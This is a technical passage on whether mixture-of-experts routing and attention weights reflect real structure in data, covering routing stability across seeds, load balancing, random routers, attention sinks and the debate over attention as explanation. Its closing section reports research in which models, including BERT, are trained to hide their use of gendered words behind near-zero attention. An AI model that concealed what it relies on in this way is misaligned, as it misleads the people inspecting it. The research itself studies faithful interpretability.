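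The divergence began with near-ties, where the last expert chosen and the first one rejected had almost the same score. A rounding error can swap them. The token then goes to a different expert, that expert receives a different update, and the two runs start to separate. After 16 training steps, a new layout had changed no more than 0.1% of the routing decisions. The tenth of decisions with the narrowest gaps between the two scores were 65 to 130 times as likely to have changed as the rest. By step 128, most decisions differed, including ones where the scores had not been close.

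A dense model, which has no router and sends every token through the same block, was far more stable at 32-bit precision, where a new layout moved its predictions only 0.12 times as far as a new seed did. At 16-bit precision, where rounding errors are larger, this ratio rose to 0.58. For the mixture of experts, it was about 0.8 at both precisions. This supports Xin's explanation that the router turns even the smallest error into a different model.

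These models had 25 to 117 million parameters and were trained on only 20 million tokens, far fewer than production models. The comparisons between model sizes and numbers of experts also used only one seed and one changed layout per setting. Routing might stabilize with much longer training or diverge further, and experiments at this scale cannot show which.

### Whether the grouping survived

A claim about the data based on expert routing depends on which tokens are grouped together, regardless of how the experts are numbered. If "stent", "artery" and "bypass" all go to expert 3 in one run and expert 11 in another, every routing decision for them has changed but the grouping is the same. The 92% figure doesn't distinguish this case from a complete change in which tokens are grouped together. All the layout runs started from the same weights, which makes widespread renumbering less likely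 than with new seeds, but experts could still have swapped roles early in training.

The figure is also strict in counting a decision as different if any one of the four chosen experts changed. There are 1,820 ways to pick four experts from 16, so two unrelated routers that used all experts equally would agree completely on about 0.05% of decisions. The observed 8% is roughly 150 times that. As a rough guide, if each of the four choices independently had a 53% probability of staying the same, compared with 25% by chance, all four would stay the same 8% of the time. A good deal of the routing may therefore have carried over.

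The same point affects Xin's finding that routing becomes less reproducible with more and smaller experts. The share of changed decisions rose from 68% with 8 experts to 94% with 16 and to practically 100% with 32 and 64. But the number of experts chosen per token also rose, from two to 16, and longer lists are harder to match exactly. The 8-expert result implies that each choice stayed the same about 57% of the time. At that rate, 90%, 99% and 100% of decisions would change in the larger models, so most of the increase may come from counting a decision as changed when any chosen expert differs. Near-ties did become more common, however, rising from 2.7% of early decisions with 8 experts to 23.3% with 64.

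The predictions drifted equally far regardless of the number of experts. Xin suggests that many small experts are largely interchangeable, so a token sent to a different one gets a similar result. If so, naming individual experts would be hard to justify, although groups of similar experts might still be stable.

### Matching experts across seeds

To test whether a grouping is reproducible, a researcher can train the same model with several seeds, run the same unseen tokens through each, and match the experts across runs before comparing them. Five seeds give ten pairs of runs. Branching several runs from one half-trained model takes less compute but doesn't provide the same evidence, since branches from a late checkpoint agree largely because of the training they share. When Xin resumed the reference run on a new layout after 84% of training, only 15% of routing decisions ended up different,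 compared with about 60% after a switch at 10%.

Suppose that two runs of a model with three experts route the same 300 tokens, and each run sends each token to one expert. The table shows how many tokens went to each combination of first-run expert and second-run expert.

| | Run B, expert 1 | Run B, expert 2 | Run B, expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A, expert 1 | 10 | 75 | 15 |
| Run A, expert 2 | 20 | 10 | 70 |
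| Run A, expert 3 | 65 | 15 | 20 |

If the researcher compares experts by number, the runs agree on 10 + 10 + 20 = 40 tokens, or 13%. The best of the six one-to-one pairings matches A1 with B2, A2 with B3 and A3 with B1, and the runs then agree on 75 + 70 + 65 = 210 tokens, or 70%. With 128 experts there are too many pairings to try, but the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the best one efficiently.

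The 70% agreement needs to be compared with what unrelated runs would give. With three equally used experts, any fixed pairing agrees on a third of the tokens by chance. Choosing the best of the six pairings raises this to about 37%, because the matching also exploits coincidences. The observed agreement is therefore a little over halfway between this chance level and perfect agreement. The inflation grows with more experts and fewer tokens, so the researcher should measure it by shuffling run B's assignments among the tokens and matching again, many times. The researcher can also reduce it by choosing the pairing on one half of the tokens and reporting the agreement on the other. For a single model, *The Expert Strikes Back* similarly compares each expert's specialisation with that of a simulated random expert.

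One-to-one matching can miss real structure. If run A has one medical expert and run B divides the same tokens between two, the best matching includes only one of them. One can avoid matching experts by checking whether pairs of tokens that share an expert in run A also tend to share one in run B. For attention weights, seed variation has served as a baseline in the debate over whether they explain outputs. Token positions are the same across runs, but heads need matching just as experts do.

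Tran and colleagues match experts by their parameters instead of their tokens. After matching, they could interpolate linearly between the parameters of two independently trained models while the loss stayed low. This suggests that the runs had found similar solutions with the experts numbered differently. It is indirect evidence about how the runs grouped tokens, though, because we cannot tell from the low loss which tokens went to which expert.

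*PRISM* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which the structure did recur. Tang and colleagues trained one vision model to imitate three others: CLIP, which connects images with text, DINOv2, which captures fine visual detail, and SAM, which outlines objects. The new model had 15 experts in each of four layers and used three at a time, plus one that was always active. In the deepest of these layers, one expert received 20.7% of the routing when the model was imitating CLIP, compared with 6.7% under an equal split. The same pattern appeared with other seeds after experts were matched across runs with the Hungarian algorithm. The three teachers used clearly different groups of experts in the early and middle layers and shared more of them in the deepest one.

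They show this with heatmaps but give no measure of agreement or chance baseline. Both would help, because matching similar-looking experts makes even random heatmaps look more alike. Their router also received the teacher's identity as an input, and the design encouraged it to keep conflicting teachers apart. The experts therefore didn't have to discover the three groups in the images, because the engineers had already supplied the division that recurred. Agreement between seeds could not have revealed this, since every seed used the same setup.

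## Separating the data's structure from the training procedure

The load-balancing rule usually used to train mixtures of experts can also produce patterns that recur with every seed. So can the requirement that an attention head's weights sum to one, even when no token is relevant.

### How load balancing separates similar tokens

Engineers balance the load for two reasons. Without balancing, a router tends to favour a few experts early in training. Those experts then improve faster and attract still more tokens, while the others hardly train at all. Balancing also saves time, because engineers place experts on different processors and one overloaded expert keeps the rest waiting. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), an early paper on large mixtures of experts, added a penalty that grew with the unevenness of the load. The most common form today is

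$$L_{\mathrm{bal}} = N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i \, p_i ,$$

where $N$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ is the share of the batch's tokens that go to expert $i$, and $p_i$ is the average probability that the router gives expert $i$. Training multiplies this loss by a small number, such as 0.008, and adds it to the loss for predicting text.

Suppose a layer has four experts and sends each token to one of them. A batch contains only medical text, and the router gives expert 1 a probability of 0.85 for every token and the other three experts 0.05 each. All the tokens go to expert 1, so the load-balancing loss is 4 × 1 × 0.85 = 3.4. If the router spread the tokens and probabilities evenly, every $f_i$ and $p_i$ would be 1/4 and the loss would be 1. Training therefore lowers expert 1's probability until some tokens go elsewhere, even though the whole batch is medical text.

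Suppose the router also receives three batches of the same size, containing law, computer code and poetry, and sends them to experts 2, 3 and 4 respectively with the same confidence. If the software calculates the loss for each batch separately and averages the results, the loss is still 3.4. If it pools the four batches first, each expert receives a quarter of the tokens and has an average probability of (0.85 + 3 × 0.05)/4 = 0.25, so the loss is 1, the same as for even routing. The routing is identical in both cases, so whether a perfect division by subject is heavily penalized depends only on how much text the engineers pool.

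So if a router doesn't sort tokens by subject, the data may still contain clear subjects that the balancing rule prevented the experts from specializing in. The rule also affects group sizes, so equal token counts across experts are not evidence that the text contains equally common categories.

### Why balancing hides what tokens have in common

Wang and colleagues give a mathematical account of this effect. They write each hidden state in a batch as $h_i = \mu + \xi_i$, where $\mu$ is the part that all the tokens share and the $\xi_i$ are individual differences that average to zero. The router $P$ turns each hidden state into scores for $E$ experts. When the scores $z$ are small, the softmax is nearly linear:

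$$\mathrm{softmax}(z)_e \approx \frac{1}{E} + \frac{1}{E}\,(z_e - \bar z),$$

where $\bar z$ is the average score. Averaging over the batch removes the individual differences, so expert $e$ has an average probability of about

$$\frac{1}{E} + \frac{1}{E}\Big( (P\mu)_e - \overline{P\mu} \Big).$$

Perfect balance requires this to equal $1/E$ for every expert, so the term in brackets must be zero. The shared part must therefore add the same amount to every expert's score, which does not change the routing.

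Two tokens from a medical text might have hidden states (2, 1) and (2, −1), which share the component (2, 0). A router with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0) responds only to the shared component and sends both tokens to expert 1. A router with rows (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1) gives the first token scores of 2 and 0 and the second token scores of 0 and 2, so it balances the load. The shared component adds 1 to every score, so it doesn't affect which expert is chosen. If the first coordinate distinguishes medical text from other text, the balanced router's assignments don't reflect that difference.

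Texts in a varied batch share only what all text has in common, which a router loses little by ignoring, while texts from one source also share a subject. Wang and colleagues suggest that this difference could explain why balancing over small batches suppresses specialisation.

The proof uses a simplified balancing loss and small scores, and it leaves out the loss for predicting text, which may reward attention to the subject. Wang and colleagues expect only a partial effect in practice. They found signs of this effect in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI trained with a balancing loss. Its hidden states become more alike in deeper layers, but its routing does not after layer 11, and the router responds less to the shared direction than to the next most important ones. Trinity-Mini-Base, which balances its experts without such a loss, doesn't show this pattern. But its makers also used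 a different optimiser, and its hidden states don't become more alike with depth, so its router has less similarity to filter out. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that the balancing loss caused the difference.

### Balancing over small and large batches

Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Demons in the Detail* because they changed only the amount of text pooled to calculate the balancing loss. They point out that most open-source training software calculates this loss separately on each group of processors. In a large training run, each group may hold only a few sequences, often from one source. Their method adds up the token counts across groups before calculating the loss.

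They trained models with 3.4 to 43 billion parameters on up to 400 billion tokens. With the usual small-batch balancing, each expert received similar shares of literature, code and mathematics, and no expert's selection frequency exceeded 0.15 on code or mathematics. When they balanced over a larger pool of text, many experts exceeded 0.2 on mathematics. The models used many of the same experts for three kinds of Chinese text, and few of these experts were prominent on code.

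Pooling also improved predictions. In the smallest model, increasing the pool from 4 sequences to 512 reduced perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 8.167 to 8.038. Weakening the small-batch penalty to an eighth of its strength reduced perplexity only to 8.159.

A larger pool contains both more tokens and more varied ones. To separate these two effects, Qiu and colleagues calculated the expert shares from a random sample of the whole batch's tokens that was no larger than the original small batch. Perplexity was 8.041, almost the same as with full pooling. The variety of the text therefore accounts for nearly all of the improvement.

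The timing of the balancing rule also matters. In a longer run of 100,000 steps, balancing over 2 sequences gave a perplexity of 7.383 and balancing over 512 gave 7.199. A model that switched from 2 to 512 after a tenth of the training reached 7.283, only about half of the gain from using 512 throughout. A router can retain effects of a balancing rule that no longer applies, so knowing only the final setting isn't enough to interpret it.

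Two other papers describe the same problem. *Advancing Expert Specialization for Better MoE* (Guo, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the usual loss often makes experts overlap and routing too uniform. *φ-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training* (Chen, Li and colleagues) argues that small-batch statistics give biased estimates of balance over the data as a whole.

The published version of *Demons in the Detail* adds that Alibaba's Qwen3 mixture-of-experts models balance over the large batch. Marsili and colleagues found their medical experts in a vision-language model from this family. If that model inherited the setting, this may partly explain why its experts were easy to associate with subjects.

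### A dataset with a known division

Qiu and colleagues could measure whether experts preferred certain subjects but not whether those preferences were right, because nobody knows how a router should divide ordinary text. In *MoE Routing Testbed*, Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) built a dataset that a router could plausibly be expected to divide by language. It contains equal amounts of Wikipedia text in German, Korean, Japanese, Chinese, Hebrew, Thai, Hindi and Arabic. They chose languages with different scripts so that even single tokens would usually reveal the language. Their basic model has one layer with 32 experts, enough for four per language, and uses four experts per token.

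Falke and colleagues compared learned routers with a *reference router* that sends each token to the four experts reserved for its language. Some tokens, such as digits, punctuation and names, appear in several languages, so the reference router leaves these to learned routing. To decide which tokens to leave, they trained a classifier to identify each token's language without seeing its neighbours, and it was right 79% of the time. They then varied how confident the classifier had to be before the reference router assigned a token by language.

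Assigning every token by language gave worse predictions than learned routing. Assigning about half the tokens by language gave the best results, and at that setting the reference router beat every learned router tested. Dividing this text by language was therefore useful for only part of it, and learned routing worked better even for some tokens whose language the classifier could identify. An expert may thus reflect a real division in the data and still receive many tokens unrelated to that division.

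Falke and colleagues measure specialisation with *routing purity*:

$$\mathrm{purity} = \frac{1}{E} \sum_{i=1}^{E} \frac{\max_d f_i^d}{f_i}.$$

Here $f_i$ is the share of all tokens that go to expert $i$, and $f_i^d$ is the share that go to expert $i$ and are in language $d$. If an expert receives 70 Thai tokens, 20 Hindi and 10 German, its purity is 0.7. Overall purity is the average over experts. With eight languages, the largest share can't be below 1/8, although Falke and colleagues give the minimum purity as 1/32. They also calculate purity only on tokens that were easy for the classifier, so it doesn't cover all the tokens an expert receives.

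A router could have high purity while leaving many experts idle. A second measure, *expert utilisation*, therefore adds up $\min(f_i, 1/E)$ over the experts. It is 1 when the load is even and 0.5 when half the experts share all the tokens equally.

They trained 98 configurations with four balancing methods, different strengths, and pools of 1 to 64 sequences. With a pool of one sequence, weaker balancing increased purity and reduced utilisation almost linearly. Larger pools allowed more of both. Pool size mattered much more than the balancing method. Some systems also limit how many tokens an expert may process and skip the excess. Stricter limits lowered the highest purity that any configuration reached.

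The same text can therefore produce experts that look like language specialists or like generalists. Purity can also vary by layer. In a deeper version with four mixture layers, every configuration had low purity in the first and much higher purity in the last, so a conclusion based on one layer may not hold for another.

Falke and colleagues trained the same 98 configurations on Dolma3, an ordinary mixture of web text and other sources. On the eight languages, better purity and utilisation scores went with lower prediction loss (rank correlation −0.80), but those scores were only weakly correlated with loss on Dolma3 (−0.28). At this scale, good predictions on ordinary text are poor evidence that a router has found a good division. Larger pools did help a 9.6-billion-parameter model trained on similar text, particularly on mathematics and scientific papers, but Falke and colleagues had no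 reference division for that text.

### Replacing the learned router

Replacing a learned router with something simpler is another way to find out what it contributes. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* does this in models of about 80 million parameters with 1,024 very small experts per layer. Its main comparison covers five designs that score experts by the angle between two vectors. They differ, for instance, in whether a token uses 12 experts at once or goes through three rounds of four. With three seeds per design, perplexity ranged from 33.93 to 34.72, and a statistical test showed that the designs were equivalent to within about 1 point.

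The study also tested two untrained routers. One scored experts with fixed random vectors and reached a perplexity of 35.03. The other, a hash router, assigned experts by a fixed rule based on the token's position and reached 36.04. Both results come from single runs. A standard linear router did better than all of these, at 32.76, but it had about five times as many routing parameters as the five designs. Giving one of those designs a similar number reduced its perplexity to 33.14.

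Mohamud, Wagner and Ravanelli (2026), in *Self-Routing*, removed the router. In a layer with eight experts, their method uses eight fixed entries of the hidden state directly as the experts' scores. The rest of the model can still learn what to put in those entries. They compared this with other routers in a model the size of GPT-2, using two of eight experts per token and no balancing loss. The table shows perplexity on two text collections, where lower is better, and accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage.

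| Routing | WikiText perplexity | LAMBADA perplexity | HellaSwag accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned router | 26.7 | 19.3 | 38.5% |
| Entries of the hidden state | 27.4 | 18.9 | 39.0% |
| Fixed random router | 27.0 | 20.1 | 38.9% |
| New random scores at every pass | 34.6 | 35.0 | 32.8% |
| No experts | 33.6 | 31.6 | 33.3% |

In a repeat with three seeds, the learned router and the hidden state's entries had almost the same validation loss, 2.711 and 2.712.

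The two studies mean different things by "random" routing, which is why it hurts performance only slightly in one and greatly in the other. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, the random vectors stay fixed throughout training, so similar hidden states keep going to the same experts, which can adapt to them. The "random" baseline of Mohamud and colleagues draws new scores each time, so every expert receives an arbitrary sample of all tokens and has nothing to specialise in. Their fixed random router performs about as well as the learned one, which agrees with the other study.

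The hash router ignores what a token means and still loses only about 2 points, probably because experts added very little in that study. A dense model with the same amount of computation per token reached 34.49, within the range of the five learned designs, and both routers that learned nothing did worse than the dense model. The study by Mohamud and colleagues is better evidence that a router need not learn, because the learned mixture reduced WikiText perplexity from 33.6 to 26.7 and the fixed random router achieved nearly all of that improvement. Some of the improvement comes from extra computation, since each token uses two full-size experts in place of one block.

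### What equal performance leaves open

Routes can be meaningful even if a fixed random router performs as well as a learned one. A fixed random router still gives similar scores to similar hidden states, so many medical tokens can end up with the same experts. Mohamud and colleagues found that experts received recognisable kinds of token without a learned router, such as one that received many punctuation marks and spaces.

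Experts also adapt to the tokens they receive. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, disabling all the experts in one of the trained models raised perplexity from 33.9 to 494.5, so the experts contributed heavily to its predictions. The study cites work by Keston Aquino-Michaels on gates in sparse attention, where learned gates beat frozen random ones by 2.2% in a model with 31 million parameters but had no advantage in one with 1.7 billion. The proposed explanation is that the model's ordinary parameters, which far outnumber its gate parameters, adjust to whatever gates they are given.

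Two different routers may also both reflect real structure in the data. Similarly, a library can shelve books by subject or by language, and readers may find them equally quickly either way.

In a small experiment on recognising emotions, the routing pattern changed considerably between two versions of a model, although the data and the accuracy did not. In *Routing Collapse in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts*, Hussamuddin and Fayyaz (2026) trained models with seven experts on 3,838 recorded utterances, using text, speech and movement. The first version combined the three sources with a simple gate, while the second first let them exchange information through attention. The average number of experts in effective use for each utterance was 1.88 in the first version and 3.25 in the second. In the run they illustrate, three of the four emotions shared a dominant expert in the first version, while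 the second divided the four emotions among three experts.

Someone might conclude from the first model alone that those three emotions are hard to tell apart, and from the second alone the opposite. Average accuracy was 66.5% and 67.8%, a difference well within the variation between seeds. However, with six seeds per version, the experiment could have missed an improvement of several points, and the routing figures come from only three seeds.

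### Attention sinks

Attention has no load-balancing loss, but its weights also contain a large pattern that does not depend on the text's meaning. In many language models, the first token receives a large share of the attention regardless of which token it is, a phenomenon known as an *attention sink*. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the share at 20 to 50% in some cases, even when the first token only marks the start of the text.

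The usual explanation is that softmax weights must sum to 1. Suppose a head draws on 100 tokens and none is relevant. If all the scores are equal, each token gets 1% and the head adds a useless average of their values to the hidden state. If the first token scores 5 and the others 0, the first token gets 60% and the other 99 share 40%, so their unwanted contribution shrinks by more than half. The first token must also contribute little itself, and it seems to. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) found that the entries of its value vector vary much less than those of other tokens' value vectors.

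*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains why the sink forms at the first token. In most language models, a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The first token is therefore available to every later token, and it is very stable because attention brings it nothing from the others.

*Attention Needs to Focus* tested the role of position by inserting a fixed, meaningless token into the text during training. The inserted token drew attention away from the first token when it was near the beginning, for example in second position, but the first token remained the sink when the inserted token was more than about 16 tokens in. So a token can become a sink because of its position in the training text, even if it has no meaning.

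Other training and design choices also affect attention weights. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites evidence that the sink depends on the optimiser and the training data, and describes a design with an extra gate on each head's output. The gate lets a head contribute nothing, which removes the reason for a sink. Two models trained on the same text could therefore give its first token very different weights.

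Models can depend on sinks even though sinks carry little meaning. The same paper describes systems that save memory by keeping only the most recent tokens. When these systems discard the first few tokens, perplexity rises by orders of magnitude, and keeping four of them brings it back down. The model's dependence on its first token doesn't show that the first word is important to the text.

Researchers still disagree about whether sinks also store information. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, cites an analysis in which the sink carries structured, global information that influences the output. That can't be true of every sink. If a model's input always starts with the same marker and each token can draw only on earlier tokens, the marker's hidden state is identical for every text, so it can't store anything about a particular text. Sinks elsewhere, such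 as those on image patches, don't have this limitation.

### Comparisons to ask for

When someone presents a routing or attention pattern as a fact about the data, a reader can ask whether it survives four changes.

The easiest test is to replace the trained router in the finished model with an untrained one, leaving the hidden states as they are. If random routers separate medical tokens nearly as well, the separation was already in the hidden states and the trained router added little. The researcher should draw many random routers, because a single one may do unusually well or badly. Repeating the test in a fully untrained model shows how much of the separation comes from vocabulary alone. With eight scripts, for instance, a few very common Thai tokens could give an expert high purity by chance.

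Mohamud and colleagues nearly run this test. They plot tokens once by the entries used for routing and once by other entries chosen at random, and tokens with the same highest-scoring expert form clearer groups in the first plot. But the routing entries are the expert scores themselves, so the first plot would show clearer groups even if those entries had no connection with meaning.

Training with a *fixed random router* from the start is a different test, because the experts and hidden states can adapt to the router. If the same tokens are still grouped together, the grouping doesn't depend on a learned router, which makes a claim about the data more credible. If they aren't, the grouping may depend on how the router learned.

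The researcher should also train with different *balancing settings*, varying both the strength of the loss and the number of sequences pooled. If a grouping appears only in a narrow range of settings, its explanation needs to include the setting. Each setting needs its own run from the beginning because early routing has lasting effects.

Finally, *shuffled data* can show which feature of the text affects routing. Shuffling the subject labels among whole documents shows how much specialisation would appear by chance. Shuffling them among individual tokens would underestimate this, because tokens from the same document resemble each other. Shuffling the words within each document keeps the vocabulary but destroys the grammar and most of the meaning. If an expert still receives the same medical words, it is responding to the words themselves rather than the meaning of the passage. Wang and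 colleagues found that routers became less confident on shuffled text, so word order does affect routing, but they didn't report whether tokens changed experts.

The equivalent test for attention is to put different words in the same positions. If the weight stays with the position when the word changes, it isn't evidence about the word. Reporting the weights with and without the attention sink also helps. A word with 4% of the attention looks unimportant beside a first token with 90%, but it has 40% of the attention left when that token is excluded.

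## Testing whether attention weights explain a model's output

People often highlight the words with the most attention to explain why a model gave its answer. This is a model claim, because it implies that the output depended on those words. An explanation is *faithful* if it identifies what the output depended on, whether or not it looks sensible. In 2019, several research groups began to test whether attention weights are faithful. The best-known papers ran different tests, and most of their results are compatible, even though the papers seem to contradict each other.

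### Attention compared with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied small models with a single attention layer. In their main design, a recurrent network (a BiLSTM) reads the text in both directions and produces one hidden state per word. The attention layer averages these hidden states, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction. They trained these models on seven classification tasks, with texts such as film reviews, news articles and hospital discharge summaries. They also trained them on four question-answering tasks and one task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. For comparison, they trained simpler models that process each word separately before averaging.

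They then ranked the words in each text by attention weight and compared this ranking with two others. One used gradients, which measure how quickly the prediction changes when a word's input changes slightly and the attention weights are held fixed. The other used *leave-one-out*, which deletes a word and records how much the prediction changes. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of words in the same order, −1 if they disagree on every pair, and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

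For the recurrent models, the average correlation between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across tasks. At 0.47, ranking words by attention and ranking them by gradient give the same order for about 74% of word pairs. At 0.08 they agree on 54%, which is little better than chance. The correlation between attention and leave-one-out scores was similar, from 0.05 to 0.44. For the simpler models, the correlation between attention and gradients was higher, from 0.48 to 0.84.

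The difference between the two designs suggests a cause. A recurrent network carries information from word to word, so the hidden state at the word "waste" also contains information about the words around it. A heat map shows each attention weight on a single word, although the weight applies to the hidden state at that word.

A low τ can also arise because most words hardly matter and their order is arbitrary. Suppose five words in a 100-word review matter, and attention ranks these five in the correct order above all the others but orders the other 95 at random. Only 485 of the 4,950 word pairs include an important word, so τ would be about 0.1 even though attention had found all five. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this problem but reply that the same noise should lower the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out, which was on average more than 0.2 higher than the correlation between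 attention and leave-one-out. This is a good reason to think that attention agrees with the other two measures less well than they agree with each other, but attention could still pick out the few most important words.

### Changing the weights

Jain and Wallace also changed the attention weights in trained models without changing the hidden states. They first shuffled each text's weights among its words 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. For many texts the change was small, even when one word had originally had a large weight.

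They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones but changed the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). For many texts, they found weights almost as different from the originals as any weights could be. In one negative film review, the model gave "waste" the most attention and predicted a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. Moving the attention to "was" left the prediction at 0.01. This search is the experimental counterpart of the null-space argument by Brunner and colleagues.

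Part of this stability comes from measuring absolute changes in probability, which can make confident predictions look more stable than they are. Shuffling the weights in the "waste" review typically moved the output by 0.006. If the output fell from 0.010 to 0.004, the predicted probability of a positive review would fall by 60%, but the test would record only a tiny change.

The diabetes task was an exception. When the model predicted that a patient had diabetes, shuffling the attention weights changed the output considerably, and it was hard to find very different weights that gave the same output. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in those records strongly indicate diabetes, so the prediction drops when those words receive less weight.

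### Removing items in order of weight

A less demanding question is whether attention weights rank the hidden states entering the attention layer by their importance to the model's decision, regardless of which words those states describe. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested this by setting some weights to zero, rescaling the rest to sum to 1, and checking whether the decision changed. Their classifiers had five or ten classes and were trained on questions from Yahoo Answers and reviews from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp. Some models applied attention to individual words, and others applied it to whole sentences in a final layer.

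Removing only the item with the highest weight nearly always affected the output more than removing a random item did. In the exceptions, the two items usually had similar weights. But removing the top item rarely changed the decision, even in models that attended to ten or fewer sentences. This may be because several sentences each contained enough evidence for the decision. For instance, a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences.

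They then removed items one after another, starting from the highest weight, until the decision changed. If a ranking is good, a few removals should be enough. They also tried a random order, an order based on the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight, and an order based on the gradient multiplied by the weight. Removing items by attention weight often took fewer removals than the random order but more than the gradient orders. Sixteen of the models had an encoder that mixed information between words or sentences before the attention layer. In each of these, the texts where the gradient order changed the decision sooner were at least 1.6 times as numerous as the texts where the attention order did. In many texts, the decision changed only after a large share of the items had been removed, even with the better orders.

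Without such an encoder, attention did as well as gradients or better, and the decision changed after far fewer removals. Models whose encoders mixed only neighbouring words fell in between. Jain and Wallace found a similar contrast between recurrent and simpler models. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention is a noisy indicator of importance. Their test doesn't show how far attention falls short of the best possible ranking, because finding the smallest set of items that changes a decision would mean trying every subset.

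### Whether alternative weights refute an explanation

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but rejected the argument from alternative weights, for two reasons. First, a model computes its attention weights with parameters trained jointly with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights separately for each text, without showing that any single model would produce all the replacements. Second, an explanation isn't false just because another one exists. If each of two sentences in a review is enough to classify it as negative, a model may rely on either.

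The second objection is right about redundant evidence, but it fits the example of "waste" and "was" less well, because "was" is no reason to dislike a film. More likely, the hidden state at "was" contained information from the rest of the sentence. If so, a weight can correctly show which hidden state the model used and still mislead a reader about which word mattered.

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests, which they ran on recurrent models for six of the classification tasks.

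They first tested whether each task needs attention by comparing ordinary models with models trained with all attention weights fixed to be equal. Equal weights lowered F1, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, only slightly on AG News (from 0.964 to 0.960) and on a task of separating hockey posts from baseball posts (from 0.942 to 0.934). They lowered it more on IMDb reviews (from 0.902 to 0.879), anemia (from 0.938 to 0.899) and diabetes (from 0.775 to 0.706). The researchers dropped AG News and the hockey and baseball task, arguing that one learns little about attention by changing the weights in a model that doesn't need them. But a model trained with attention may still depend on it even if a different model can do without it, just as experts can matter to a model that would have performed equally well with a fixed random router.

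The second test measured how much attention weights vary across eight ordinary training runs with different seeds. On short film reviews (SST), the weights were surprisingly similar across seeds. On the diabetes data, the weights for patients without the disease varied a great deal from seed to seed, so finding very different weights for these patients is less remarkable than it first seemed.

In the third test, they gave the attention weights to a simpler model that processes each word without seeing its neighbours. It had to use these weights to average its words. The table shows its F1 scores with weights from four sources. The last source is a model they trained to imitate the original predictions with different attention.

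| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Imitating model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simpler model more than its own learned weights did, so they are not arbitrary. The imitating model's weights were much worse, except on the anemia dataset. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute the exception to that dataset's many positive cases, which tend to contain a few telling words, and note that the imitating model's weights also differed less from the originals there.

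However, this test concerns a second model. It shows that the weights mark words useful for the task, which is closer to a claim about the data than about what the recurrent model relied on. The weights may also reveal the recurrent model's prediction, because it reads the whole text before assigning them. For example, if it put most of its attention on the first word of positive reviews and the last word of negative ones, the weights could help the simpler model classify reviews even if neither word mattered.

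The fourth test met the demand for a single model that produces the alternative weights. The imitating model's training objective rewarded predictions close to the original's and attention far from it:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b).$$

The first term measures how much the predictions of the imitating model $a$ differ from those of the original model $b$, and the second measures how much their attention weights differ. A larger $\lambda$ pushes the attention weights of $a$ further from those of $b$. Models with similar predictions but different attention weights exist for all four remaining tasks. On IMDb, the average divergence between the weights reached 0.615 out of a maximum of 0.69, with an F1 score of 0.905. On diabetes, a divergence of 0.409 did not lower the score, but at 0.646 the score had fallen from 0.775 to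 0.690. On most tasks, replacing the weights separately for each text had exaggerated how freely they could vary.

Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge that the fourth test partly confirms Jain and Wallace's argument. It shows that accurate predictions don't determine where a model's attention goes. That doesn't prove the original model's attention is unfaithful, because the imitating model has different parameters and may rely on different words.

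### Low attention on a word that the model uses

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, asked whether a model can use a word while giving it almost no attention. They chose words that a developer might want to hide, such as "he" and "Ms.", and added a penalty to the training objective:

$$\mathcal{R} = -\lambda \log(1 - m),$$

where $m$ is the total attention on those words. With $\lambda = 1$, putting half the attention on them costs 0.69 and putting 1% on them costs 0.01. The penalty doesn't discourage the model from using the words in other ways.

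The researchers chose tasks in which the words to hide improve accuracy, so a model that keeps its accuracy must still be using them. In the first task, models decided whether a biography described a surgeon or another physician. In the second, they identified a person's gender from a biography that the researchers had labelled by its pronouns. In the third, they judged a film review followed by an unrelated Wikipedia sentence, and the words to hide were the entire review. The percentages in brackets in the table show the share of attention on the words to hide.

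| Task and model | Accuracy without the words | Ordinary training | Training with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation, recurrent | 93.3% | 96.4% (50.3%) | 96.4% (0.08%) |
| Gender, recurrent | 63.3% | 100% (96.8%) | 100% (below 0.000001%) |
| Film review, recurrent | 49.1% | 76.9% (77.7%) | 60.6% (0.04%) |
| Film review, BERT | 50.4% | 90.8% (59.0%) | 90.9% (below 0.01%) |

The recurrent model lost accuracy on film reviews, perhaps because it was too small to satisfy both aims. BERT, a larger transformer, did not.

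Pruthi and colleagues found two ways the models compensated for low attention on gender words. In recurrent models, the neighbouring hidden states carried the information. When the researchers set the remaining attention on gender words to zero, the recurrent model still identified gender correctly in over 99% of cases. A simpler model that did not mix information between words fell to about 50% in the same test, so it had depended on the tiny weights. Its vectors for gender words had grown much longer during training, which made up for the low attention.

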